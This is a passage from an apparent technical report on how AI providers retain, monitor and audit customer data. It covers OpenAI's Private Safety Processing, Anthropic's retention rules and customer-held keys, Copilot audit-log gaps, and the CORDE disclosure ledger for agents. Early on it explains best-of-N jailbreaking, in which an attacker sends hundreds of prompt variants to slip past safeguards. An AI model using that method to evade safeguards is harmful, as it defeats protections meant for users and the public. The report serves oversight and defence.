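OpenAI said that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. That is a real advantage, because OpenAI had no stored copies of their prompts that a court could order it to preserve. But these customers' protection depended on the scope of this order. OpenAI's servers still handled their prompts as readable text, and a broader order might have required the company to start saving it. OpenAI could have complied by changing its software, and customers could not have seen the change. A similar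 change to Apple's stateless servers would require a new release that appears in a public log.

### Why Anthropic started keeping data

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applies to these models and their successors, which Anthropic calls Covered Models, including when they run on other companies' cloud platforms. It mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans.

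Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 works is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The attempts are easy to recognise when seen together, but any one of them may look like a strange, harmless question.

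Espionage and extortion campaigns can be harder to recognise because the individual requests may be ordinary technical work. A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to link them. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to ask a certain kind of question. One such question raises the odds that the user is an attacker from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to justify blocking the user. If the same user asks 15 such questions, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, to more than three to one in favour of an attack. Real questions are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a classifier that keeps no record of earlier questions cannot combine the evidence from them.

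Anthropic also had to consider stolen accounts. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, including cases of stolen business login details. The thief's requests arrive under a trusted customer's name, so the provider has to notice unusual activity, which requires some record of how the account is normally used.

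By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company also denied that it wanted the data for training, and says it does not train on business data without explicit permission.

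These controls are reasonable protection against a curious employee, but they do less for a bank or law firm whose own rules restrict who may hold its clients' information. Such a firm has a problem as soon as Anthropic has a copy, even if nobody opens it. OpenAI aimed its alternative at these customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI believed it could serve its most advanced models safely to businesses without retaining their data.

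### One flagged request in Private Safety Processing

OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. It accepts Anthropic's main argument, that serious misuse may be visible only across several interactions, and adds the risk that an AI agent may keep working after its user has told it to stop. But OpenAI disagrees that the provider has to hold the content.

Suppose the software company from the hospital example builds its assistant on an OpenAI model, and a thief steals one of the company's passwords. The thief then sends the assistant three requests that an IT department could also have sent. On Monday, the thief asks how a hospital's remote login system works. On Wednesday, the thief asks for help with a script that lists the machines on a network. On Friday, the thief asks for ways to move large files without slowing the network down.

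1. Each request reaches OpenAI's servers, which decrypt it so that the model can read it. Existing safety systems examine the request on its own and find nothing serious.
2. The prompt and answer go into encrypted storage on infrastructure that the software company controls. OpenAI keeps no copy after processing.
3. Automated software examines the week's related interactions together. On Friday, it identifies a possible cyber attack.
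4. OpenAI receives an alert with a category and a severity, such as "cyber attack, high". Its staff do not receive the prompts.
5. The software company receives the full alert, looks up the three requests in its own records and discovers the stolen password.
6. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. If the software company wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant requests.

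The software company controls the storage, so it can cut off access to the records. But while the system is running, the scanning software needs readable text, just as the model does, so it must be able to decrypt the records. The customer controls the key and can withdraw access later, but until then the software can read the text.

The alert's narrow format could limit how much data leaks. If there were 20 categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 80 forms and carry log₂ 80, or about 6.3, bits of information. A medical note of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, so a program designed to leak it would need nearly 1,300 alerts, which the customer would notice. This limit helps only if the program can send OpenAI nothing but alerts. A customer could confirm that by attesting the program and inspecting its code, but neither OpenAI's announcement nor its guide to data controls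 describes a way to do so. Both refer customers to a technical white paper, and the guide also points to separate setup instructions. A customer should get a specific answer about attestation before relying on the system, because customer-controlled storage does not provide attestation.

The arrangement also shifts responsibility to the software company, because OpenAI's customer is the company rather than the hospital. The company promised the hospital that it would keep nothing once the assistant had answered, but it now has to store the prompts so that OpenAI's software can examine them. It may therefore break its promise even if OpenAI keeps its own. The company would have to tell the hospital about the records, protect them, and perhaps hand them over if a court ordered it to. A log of every disclosure, such as the one in the research system CORDE, could at least let the hospital see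 the safety reports.

#### The version that uses OpenAI's storage

OpenAI's August announcement also described an option for customers who do not provide storage. OpenAI keeps the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of those keys. The alerts work the same way. OpenAI calls this option "Private Retention" in its guide to distinguish it from zero data retention. OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review.

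OpenAI reserves the right, after notifying a customer in writing, to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for that customer and apply Private Retention instead. People will not review the retained content "unless required by applicable law". If OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt the records, such a review would require either the customer's help or a change to the software that has access to the key. The company may therefore be able to read the data even if its staff do not have the key.

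In more severe cases, OpenAI can impose Safety Retention. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. Here too, it must notify the customer. The two companies' policies are closer than the August headlines suggested, because OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from individual customers and Anthropic now exempts some customers from its retention requirement.

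### Anthropic moves the records to the customer

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after business customers raised concerns about how it would store and review their information. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can keep the records used for safety monitoring in their own cloud accounts at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate.

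A customer has to choose each of the main protections separately, including storage in its own account, its own encryption keys, and fully automated review with no human review by Anthropic. Choosing only storage in its own account would not rule out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

Anthropic lists the new arrangement in its API documentation, but the rollout is still in progress. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a phased introduction that began in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary exemption, including in response to misuse.

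Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the companies' positions in August, before Anthropic's announcement. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. He considered OpenAI's design entirely feasible but saw verification as the difficult part.

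Moving the investigation to the customer gives the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers that they will now have to find people to deal with the alerts. A large bank already has such a team, but a small software company may not, and an attack there could continue because nobody read the alert.

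The hardest case is a customer who is the attacker. Alerting that customer achieves nothing, and the customer could delete incriminating records or alter them before the scanning software compares them with later ones. The provider could detect alterations by keeping a hash of each record, but it could not recover a deleted record. If the provider knows only the alert's category and severity, it must either trust its classifier and cut off a customer who may be innocent, or let a possible attack continue. Anthropic's original rule handles this case better because the company's reviewers can read the conversation and clear up a false alarm. Keeping the records on the customer's side seems the better tradeoff for the much larger number of honest customers with strict confidentiality duties.

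### What a customer-held key can show

Customer-held keys usually work in two layers. In OpenAI's description of its existing Enterprise Key Management service, OpenAI generates a data key, which encrypts the content. The customer keeps a master key in a key service at its own cloud provider, and that service encrypts the data key. To read the content later, OpenAI has to ask the customer's key service to decrypt the data key. The master key never has to leave the service, which can refuse the request and can record it.

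A cloud company's audit logs give the customer evidence from a source that the AI provider does not control. Anthropic tells customers that these logs record every operation it performs with their encryption key. Customers may have to turn the logs on first. *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS*, Anthropic's guide, warns that the relevant logs are off by default in Google's cloud, so a customer who overlooks the setting has no record of the key's use.

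Even a complete key log does not list every read. Asking the key service to decrypt a data key for every record would be slow, so providers often keep a decrypted data key in memory and reuse it. Zep, which supplies memory for AI agents, says in its documentation that decryption with such a cached key creates no entry in the customer's key log. One entry could therefore represent a single read or thousands over the following minutes. The customer also cannot tell from the entry whether the text went to a classifier or an employee's screen.

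The customer can also delete data by destroying the master key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* states that Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data within about an hour after the customer disables the key. A customer can test part of this by disabling a key for some unimportant data and checking that the service stops working. OpenAI similarly warns that data encrypted under a customer's key is permanently inaccessible without it, so losing the key by accident also deletes the data.

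The customer's key covers only some of the data. Anthropic applies it to data written after it takes effect, so older records stay under Anthropic's own keys. The documentation also refers to some data that Anthropic can preserve outside the customer's key. More importantly, the prompt was readable when it arrived. If the provider copied it before encrypting the record, that copy stays readable after the key is destroyed.

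| The provider's claim | What the customer can check | What the customer cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The records are in the customer's storage | The files, the access rules and the log of who opened them | Whether another copy exists elsewhere |
| The provider needs the customer's key to read them | Requests in the key service's log | Reads with a cached data key, and what the text was used for |
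| Disabling the key ends access | Whether the service stops working | Whether anyone saved a data key or readable text earlier |
| The provider receives only the alert category and severity | The alerts that the customer also receives | Whether the scanning software sends anything else |
| Staff do not read the content | Access records, where the provider supplies them | Whether those records are complete |

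Everything in the middle column concerns data that the customer already knows about. This is a substantial improvement on the older form of zero data retention, which gave the customer almost nothing to inspect, but it creates a stored record that the older form was supposed to avoid.

### Why deletion is harder to prove than storage

Storage is fairly easy to prove. Suppose the hospital pays a company to store an archive and wants to know that the company still has it. The hospital picks a fresh random number and asks for the hash of that number combined with the archive. The company cannot have prepared the answer in advance, so it needs the archive to compute it. The hospital can check the answer by computing the same hash from its own copy.

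Random sampling makes this cheap for a large archive. If the company has lost 1% of the blocks that make up the archive, and the hospital asks about 460 blocks chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing block is

1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰

or about 99%. The hospital needs the same 460 questions whether the archive has a million blocks or a billion.

No equivalent question can prove deletion. A company that has kept a secret copy can ignore it and give exactly the same answers as a company that has deleted the file, so the hospital cannot tell the two apart from anything they send. A signed certificate of deletion therefore records a promise. It may help in court if the promise turns out to be false, but it contains no evidence that the file is gone.

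Researchers have found ways to prove deletion in special cases. For a small device with 64 kilobytes of memory, a verifier can send 64 kilobytes of random data and ask the device to return it. If the device returns the data correctly, has no other memory and cannot send data elsewhere, the random data must have overwritten everything it held before. This does not work for a data centre, because outsiders do not know how much storage it has and it is connected to the internet. Cryptographers have also designed schemes that use quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. These schemes let the recipient of an encrypted message prove that it destroyed the message before it got the key. That would not help with a language model, which has to read the prompt to answer it. Once the provider has readable text, it can copy the text without leaving any trace in the quantum state.

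Fake secrets planted in prompts, like those that led OpenRouter to disconnect three AI providers, can expose a retained copy only if somebody misuses it. This method will miss a copy left untouched in a forgotten backup, which a thief could still steal or a court could order preserved years later.

Nobody can directly test that no copy of the text was kept, so a customer has to look for evidence of which program ran on the machine that handled it, where that program could write, and which connections it could open. Apple and Meta provide some of that evidence through attestation and published software. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far concentrated on giving customers control of the records they know about. Customers who inspect those records still have only the provider's word about what happened to the readable prompt before it was stored.

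## Microsoft 365 Copilot: access rules and access logs that missed what the model read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It searches an organisation's own emails and documents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers worry mainly about copies of the prompts they send, but Copilot's customers also need to know which emails and documents the model reads. Microsoft lets administrators set rules to limit what Copilot reads and check an access log afterwards. In 2025, a researcher disclosed that the log could miss files Copilot had used. In early 2026, Copilot summarised confidential emails that a rule should have kept from it.

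### How a document reaches the model

Suppose the hospital keeps its letters in SharePoint, Microsoft's online document store, and a doctor asks Copilot what a specialist advised about a patient's allergy. Microsoft describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The doctor's question goes from Word or Outlook to Copilot.
2. Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, which connects Microsoft's programs to the organisation's data, and in a search index.
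3. The search returns only items that the doctor has permission to open.
4. Copilot adds the relevant text to the question and sends both to the language model. Microsoft calls this grounding.
5. The model's answer goes back through Copilot to the doctor.

The access decision comes at step 3, before the model has any text, and the model plays no part in it. Copilot also produces an audit record of each interaction. Microsoft says this record should include the user, the time, and every file or email that Copilot accessed to produce the answer, with fields for each item's sensitivity label and any policy that blocked it. But the access decision and the writing of the record are separate operations, so a programming mistake can affect one without the other.

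The index finds text by meaning as well as by exact words. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. If each vector had only two numbers, "allergy" might be (0.9, 0.2), "penicillin reaction" (0.8, 0.3) and "parking permit" (0.1, 0.9). "Allergy" is then about 0.14 from "penicillin reaction" and about 1.06 from "parking permit", so a search for "allergy" would find the letter about penicillin.

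Microsoft builds this index automatically, and administrators can exclude a whole SharePoint site from it but cannot turn it off. Because the index is separate from the original files, it can hold text that the original store would not release. For example, Microsoft explains that an item imported from another company's software with the status "Deny all" is in the index even though no user can view it. Only a check at search time keeps such an item out of an answer.

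#### Labels and encryption

The hospital may want a doctor to be able to read a letter but not want an AI model to process it. Permissions alone cannot do this, because Copilot can use whatever the doctor can open. The hospital can instead give the letter a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that bars Copilot from using anything with that label. Copilot may still list the letter as a source but should not use its content.

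According to Microsoft, the rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive. It also does not protect a sensitive letter that nobody has labelled. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control for such items to its Cowork assistant, with release estimated for January 2027.

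A label can also encrypt the letter. Copilot will then return its content only if the doctor has a right called EXTRACT as well as the right to view the letter, so the hospital can let doctors read the letter but stop Copilot from returning it by withholding EXTRACT. This protection relies on Microsoft's software to check the rights correctly. Emails encrypted with S/MIME, a standard in which the recipient normally holds the key, have stronger protection. Microsoft says Copilot does not return them at all, and a mistake in a DLP rule should not change that, because Copilot's search has no key to decrypt them.

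### The missing log entries of 2025

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, was testing a product that used Microsoft's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had accessed the file, and he soon found that he could make this happen on demand. He describes the discovery and Microsoft's response in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

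The flaw could hide what people did with files they already had permission to open, though it didn't give anyone access to new ones. If an employee about to join a competitor opens a hundred client files directly, SharePoint records it. The employee could have kept the files' names out of the log by asking Copilot for their contents instead. Employees could also cause gaps in the log by accident, as Korman's discovery shows.

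Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025), a blog post for administrators, describes a test after the fix in which the record correctly listed the files. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier, so the log may have been unreliable for at least a year.

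Microsoft does not appear to have published the cause. The symptoms suggest that the software logged file access in a separate step from reading the file, so a request could skip that step and still get the text.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. It told Korman that customers did not need to install anything, and on 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw. This was a poor decision, because the repair could not restore missing entries. A hospital investigating a leak from that spring would need to know that a file's absence from the log was weak evidence that nobody had used it. Some organisations also rely on these logs to meet legal duties, including under US health privacy law.

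### The confidential emails of 2026

The second failure involved the DLP rule for labelled items. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders appeared unaffected.

Customers discovered the problem and first reported it on 21 January 2026, according to the blog. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's alerts, notes that this might be the date of the first reports or the date the fault began. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours. On 20 February, it said the fix had reached most affected systems, according to TechInformed. Some customers were exposed for about a month, and possibly longer.

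In its first alert, Microsoft told customers that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave little indication that a security rule had failed. The alert attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported the problem two weeks later. On 18 February, Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. The public notices did not include the date the faulty code entered service, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails Copilot had processed.

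Microsoft later said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is an important limit on the harm, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the rule was meant to keep the text away from the AI model, and Copilot processed it anyway. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which may be true of the customers' settings, but those settings had no effect on these two folders.

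The blog's author ran one of the affected systems and learned of the fault only from a reader's comment. If the audit log was complete, an administrator might have found the fault earlier by searching the log for emails labeled confidential that Copilot had read. But few administrators would think to search for access they had already forbidden.

A more direct check is to plant a labelled email about an invented project and ask Copilot about it. The blog's author did this after the fix, and Copilot correctly refused to disclose the content. A hospital could automate this test and run it daily, but it would need a test email in every folder, because a test that used only an inbox email would have passed throughout January.

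Testing is also the only way to find out when a new rule starts working. Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026) found in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* that new rules, including one to keep external email from Copilot, took days. During that time, Microsoft's administration website showed synchronisation as complete.

Attestation would probably not have prevented either failure, because the mistakes were in Microsoft's genuine software. Outsiders who could read the code might have found them.

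### Logging at the assistant, the index and the store

An invented example shows what a log can record at each point. At 2 a.m., the indexing service reads a patient's letter from the document store and copies its text into the index. At 10 a.m., a doctor asks Copilot a question, and Copilot uses a passage from the indexed copy.

The store's log shows that the indexing service read the letter at 2 a.m., but has no entry for 10. The index's log shows that a search on the doctor's behalf returned the passage at 10. The assistant's log can connect the passage to the doctor's question only if a programmer wrote an instruction to record it and the program reached that instruction.

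If the hospital withdrew the doctor's permission at 9 a.m., the store would block the doctor from opening the letter at 10, but the index would still contain the text. Copilot could still receive that text if the index did not yet have the new permissions. Microsoft says its index applies each user's current access rights. Customers can test this but cannot verify it for every search.

| Where the log is kept | What it can show | What it can miss |
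|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Who asked, and which items the answer used | Any read that the programmers did not instrument |
| Search index | Which passages each search returned, and for whom | Files opened without a search, and what the assistant did with the passages |
| Document store | When a person or program opened the original | Later uses of text copied into the index |

The assistant's log is the most useful for an investigation, but also the easiest to leave incomplete, because programmers have to add each type of event. *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) tested an early version of the rule for labelled files and found that it created no audit records when it blocked something. Microsoft is still adding events. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two that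 record when somebody opens the tools in Purview, the software administrators use to manage these rules and search the logs.

An auditor can find gaps by comparing the index's log with the assistant's. If the index recorded supplying five passages and the assistant recorded using four, the auditor could ask what happened to the fifth. The assistant might have discarded it, so the logs would also have to show which passages went to the model. A safer design would send all text to the model through one small program that writes the log entry before releasing the text. If the program could not write the entry, it would withhold the text.

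Random tests can detect log entries that go missing by chance, but they are less effective against deliberate misuse. Somebody who knew how to trigger the flaw Korman reported could have avoided the log every time, while hundreds of ordinary tests might have found nothing. Cryptographic protection, like that used for the log in the research system CORDE, can expose later changes to an entry but cannot recover an entry that the software never wrote.

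Even a complete list of files may not explain what happened. Bertram (2026), in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*, describes records that show the user, the time and the files but not the prompt. The prompt can be missing because the system never captured it or because the investigator lacks permission to read it. When Copilot keeps prompts and answers, it stores them in the user's mailbox, where the organisation can search them for a court case. The law firm Redgrave warns that a record of Copilot consulting a file could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand the file.

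### Logs of the cloud company's own staff

Copilot's audit records track what the hospital's employees do. To check the promise that the operator's staff cannot read its data, the hospital needs a log of what those staff do.

Google Cloud offers a log of its staff's access to customer data, called Access Transparency. Google says each entry records the data affected, what the employee did, when and why, along with the employee's location, employer and job category. A hospital could use the log to check whether an access matched a support request it had made.

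Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the kinds of access that create no log entry. One is access by staff the customer has authorized through its own permission settings. Their actions appear in a different log if the customer has turned it on. Another is work that does not target customers' content, such as calculating the average size of records in a database.

The exception for Google's standard automated systems matters most for AI. Google reviews and authorises the code these systems run, but a program that reads every document to build an index could qualify for the exception and leave no log entry. Access Transparency is therefore good evidence about Google staff opening files, but much weaker evidence about what Google's software reads.

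With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see the hospital's content to repair a fault must first get the hospital's approval. Microsoft's *Manage Customer Lockbox requests* says that a request expires after 12 hours if nobody responds. An approved engineer gets access for a limited time, and the log records what the engineer does. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, says that the engineer must act within four hours of approval. Microsoft says that Lockbox also covers Copilot prompts and answers through its support for Microsoft's email service.

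A separate version covers Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform for other companies' software. Microsoft says an automated system first checks the engineer's request, and a manager at Microsoft may have to approve it before it goes to the customer. But a guide from the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) lists cases in which access can occur without a request to the customer, including emergencies, accidental exposure of data to an engineer and legal demands from outside Microsoft.

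Lockbox gives a customer more control than Access Transparency because it can stop an access, while Access Transparency only reports it. Both help protect against a curious employee, who would have to get around the company's access system, but they offer little protection against the company itself. Google and Microsoft run the software that creates the log entries, so either could omit or falsify one, and the customer has no independent record to compare them with. A log from another company's key service could provide part of that record, but it would miss uses of cached keys.

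Access logs can omit government access. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* says that Google's policy is to direct governments to ask the customer for data. But if the law forbids Google to notify the customer, Access Transparency creates no entry. A hospital with an empty log therefore cannot tell whether nobody at Google opened its files or somebody did under a secrecy order.

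## CORDE: a log of everything an AI agent sends out

Microsoft 365 Copilot's log missed some files, probably because reading a file and recording it were separate operations. CORDE, a research system from the company Acompany, is designed to prevent an AI agent from sending out a user's data until a log that the user can read contains the exact content, the recipient and a reason. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) describes the design and tests it on a working agent.

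### Why a TEE does not confine an agent

A TEE stops the operator from reading the memory of the software inside it, but that software can still open a network connection or write to a disk, and an agent often has to do both. Suppose the hospital's assistant runs in a TEE, and a doctor asks whether a patient's rash could come from a new antibiotic. The model may need to search the web, which would send part of what the doctor typed to the search company. Blocking all outside requests would make the assistant much less useful, but allowing all of them would let patients' details leave without the hospital knowing.

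Operators may also need some of the data to find out why the assistant failed or whether someone is misusing it, which is the purpose of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

One option is to filter what the agent sends out, for example by restricting its format or having another model remove names. Shiina and colleagues point out that filtered text still carries information about the user and may reveal more than anyone intended. They propose a rule called "confine or declare" that works alongside any filter. User data stays inside the TEE by default and may leave only after the system declares it by recording its exact content, its recipient and the stated reason where the user can inspect them.

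The rule covers everything the software derives from the user's data, such as summaries and search queries, except encrypted answers to the user and data in encrypted storage that only the AI service can unlock.

The operator stores the declarations. Sending each one to the doctor and waiting for an acknowledgment would be the simplest way to apply the rule, but the agent would then stop whenever the doctor was offline. Because the operator runs the log of its own disclosures, much of the design is there to stop it from hiding any.

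### One web search, from question to release

The model and the agent software run in one TEE, and the log runs in another. The log is a ledger, an append-only record that several servers keep synchronized. The system handles the doctor's question about the rash as follows.

1. Before sending the question, the hospital's gateway attests the AI service. The service also reports the measurement and public key of the ledger it uses, and the gateway compares both with the values it expects.
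2. The agent software puts the question in a labelled container that carries the doctor's identity. Ordinary code cannot open the container.
3. The model asks for a web search for "amoxicillin rash adult". The query gets the doctor's label too, because the model derived it from the question.
4. The software declares the query by sending the ledger a record with the doctor's identity, the query, the recipient and a reason.
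5. The ledger gives the record the next number in the doctor's series and copies it to a majority of its servers. This commits the record, making it a permanent part of the history, and the ledger sends a confirmation.
6. The software releases the query. The function that contacts the search company accepts only declared data, checks that the recipient matches the record, and can use each declaration only once.
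7. The search results come back with the doctor's label on them, so a follow-up search needs its own declaration.

If the confirmation does not arrive, the search does not happen. The software also cannot change the query between declaring it and sending it.

The log would also give the hospital some evidence about what the agent reads. If the patient records are in a database outside the TEE, the agent has to send a request for each one, and CORDE logs that request. The hospital could then see which records the agent asked for, but not what the database returned.

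### Checking that no path avoids the log

This procedure helps only if the agent software cannot send data out any other way. Shiina and colleagues wrote the software in Rust, a programming language whose compiler checks that each piece of data has the type a function expects. Labelled data and declared data have different types, so a program that passes an undeclared query to the library's sending function does not compile.

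But the software has to read the text at some point, for instance to tell whether it is a finished answer or a search request. It does this inside marked blocks of code, where the text is readable. Code in a block could copy the text to a file, and the type check would not detect it. A separate tool therefore analyses each block, along with the functions it calls, and rejects code that writes to anything outside the block without authorisation.

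A program can leak user data without sending any of the user's words. For example, it might open one web page if the doctor's note mentions HIV and a different page if it does not. Anyone who sees the request learns something about the diagnosis. CORDE treats everything that comes out of a marked block as user data, even fixed text, so the program would have to declare either request.

The test agent had six marked blocks totaling 184 lines of code. They call so much library code that the tool had to inspect 41,622 statements, most of them in Rust's standard library. All six blocks passed, and the analysis took less than eight minutes, which is fast enough to repeat for every release.

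The tool does not analyze the components the researchers chose to trust, including the server that runs the model, the code that exchanges messages with outside tools, and the library that writes the declarations. Those need a separate review. The analysis is therefore good evidence about the agent's own logic but much weaker evidence about the service as a whole.

### Four ways a log can mislead its reader

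Suppose the assistant sends a patient's details to the wrong company, and the operator wants to keep this from the hospital. The log could mislead the hospital in four ways:

- Tampering: the operator alters or deletes the record.
- Rollback: the operator brings back an older, genuine version of the log from before the disclosure.
- Split view: the operator keeps two logs and shows the hospital the one without the disclosure.
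- Incompleteness: the disclosure never entered any log.

Rollback is the least obvious, because all the data involved is authentic. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users recover backed-up secrets with a short PIN. Software in a TEE counts wrong guesses and stops accepting them after a fixed number. A dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the software, restore the old count from storage and start again. Encrypting the count would not help, since the old version is correctly encrypted too.

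#### Numbers, a fresh reply and a fixed key

CORDE deals with tampering and rollback when the hospital retrieves its records. Suppose the doctor's agent has made 12 declarations. The hospital sends the ledger a fresh nonce, and the ledger signs a reply containing the nonce, the doctor's identity and the number 12. The hospital then fetches the records, each with signed evidence that ties its content to the doctor and to its number.

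If the operator has altered record 7, the signature check fails. If it has deleted record 7, the hospital sees a gap between 6 and 8. An old reply from when there were only nine records would contain the wrong nonce. The operator cannot produce a new reply with the number 9, because the signing key and the latest count are inside the ledger's TEE.

These checks would not detect a split view. The operator could start two ledgers with the same approved software, and both would pass attestation. The operator could then send the agent's declarations to one ledger and show the hospital the other, whose records would also be numbered without a gap.

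CORDE prevents this by giving each ledger an identity. Each ledger generates a key pair inside its TEE when it starts. Each copy of the AI service works with only one ledger and reports that ledger's public key during attestation. The hospital later checks its records against the same key, so records from any other ledger fail the check.

Saved conversations could have been a way around this. After the doctor logs off, another copy of the AI service might load the conversation and send its declarations to a different ledger. CORDE's ledger therefore also holds the key to the saved conversations and releases it only to a service that has the approved measurement and uses the same ledger.

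#### When the ledger fails

A TEE loses its memory when it crashes, so the ledger runs on several servers. CORDE builds the ledger on Microsoft software described in *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023). With *n* servers, the software keeps working after up to (*n* − 1)/2 crashes, rounded down. CORDE's tests used three servers, so the ledger could survive the loss of one.

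If too many servers lose their memory, the operator has to start a new ledger with a new key, and the hospital gets an error when it asks for its old records. CORDE does not restore the ledger from storage because the stored copy might be an old version. Restoring an older version is sometimes legitimate, for example after a fault has corrupted the data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that allows this when a policy authorises it.

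The operator can still hide a disclosure by destroying the ledger. The hospital would know that something had gone wrong, but not what the records contained or whether the loss was an accident. Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator avoids causing visible errors because it wants to keep users' trust. A hospital would be safer downloading its new records every night, because it could still verify the signatures on those copies if the ledger were destroyed. The researchers suggest keeping a separate copy for each user as a possible extension.

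### Hash chains and outside witnesses

Many proposals for logging AI agents use a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the previous one. Auditors recommended this simpler structure for WhatsApp's software log. Examples include *aiAuthZ* (2026), which also numbers its entries, and *Agent Audit Trail*, an individual's IETF draft that is not an agreed standard.

Editing one entry breaks the hash chain at that point. But someone who controls the whole log can edit the entry and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will verify. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a complete rewrite is detectable only if somebody outside has kept a copy of the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that users of an append-only log must still trust its operator.

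A Merkle tree has a similar weakness if nobody compares the roots that different readers receive. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues conclude that readers have to treat each web certificate log as a trusted third party. Independent witnesses reduce the trust required. Each witness checks that a log's new version extends the last version that witness signed, and then signs the new one. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends that readers require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses.

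Suppose there are *M* witnesses and the reader requires *N* signatures. The log's operator needs *N* signatures on each of two conflicting versions to get both accepted. At least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must then have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With 15 witnesses and a minimum of ten signatures, the operator would need five dishonest witnesses, and the reader can tolerate five that are out of service.

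Witnesses also help against rollback. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines each signature as a dated statement of the largest consistent version of the log that the witness has seen. A reader can therefore reject a version whose signatures are too old.

transparency.dev reports that 15 specially built witness devices are in use with custodians. But a single team, TrustFabric, runs the network and lends it its reputation, so the devices are less independent than their number suggests.

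Shiina and colleagues use a TEE for the ledger so that they do not have to rely on outside parties, but their users have to trust the hardware maker, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge for their own software. The ledger could use both a TEE and outside witnesses. Its software already signs the root of a Merkle tree, and witnesses could sign it too without seeing any user's data. An attacker who broke into the TEE would then also need enough dishonest witnesses to rewrite the history.

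### Events that never reach the log

Neither hash chains nor witnesses can reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another agent-logging design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

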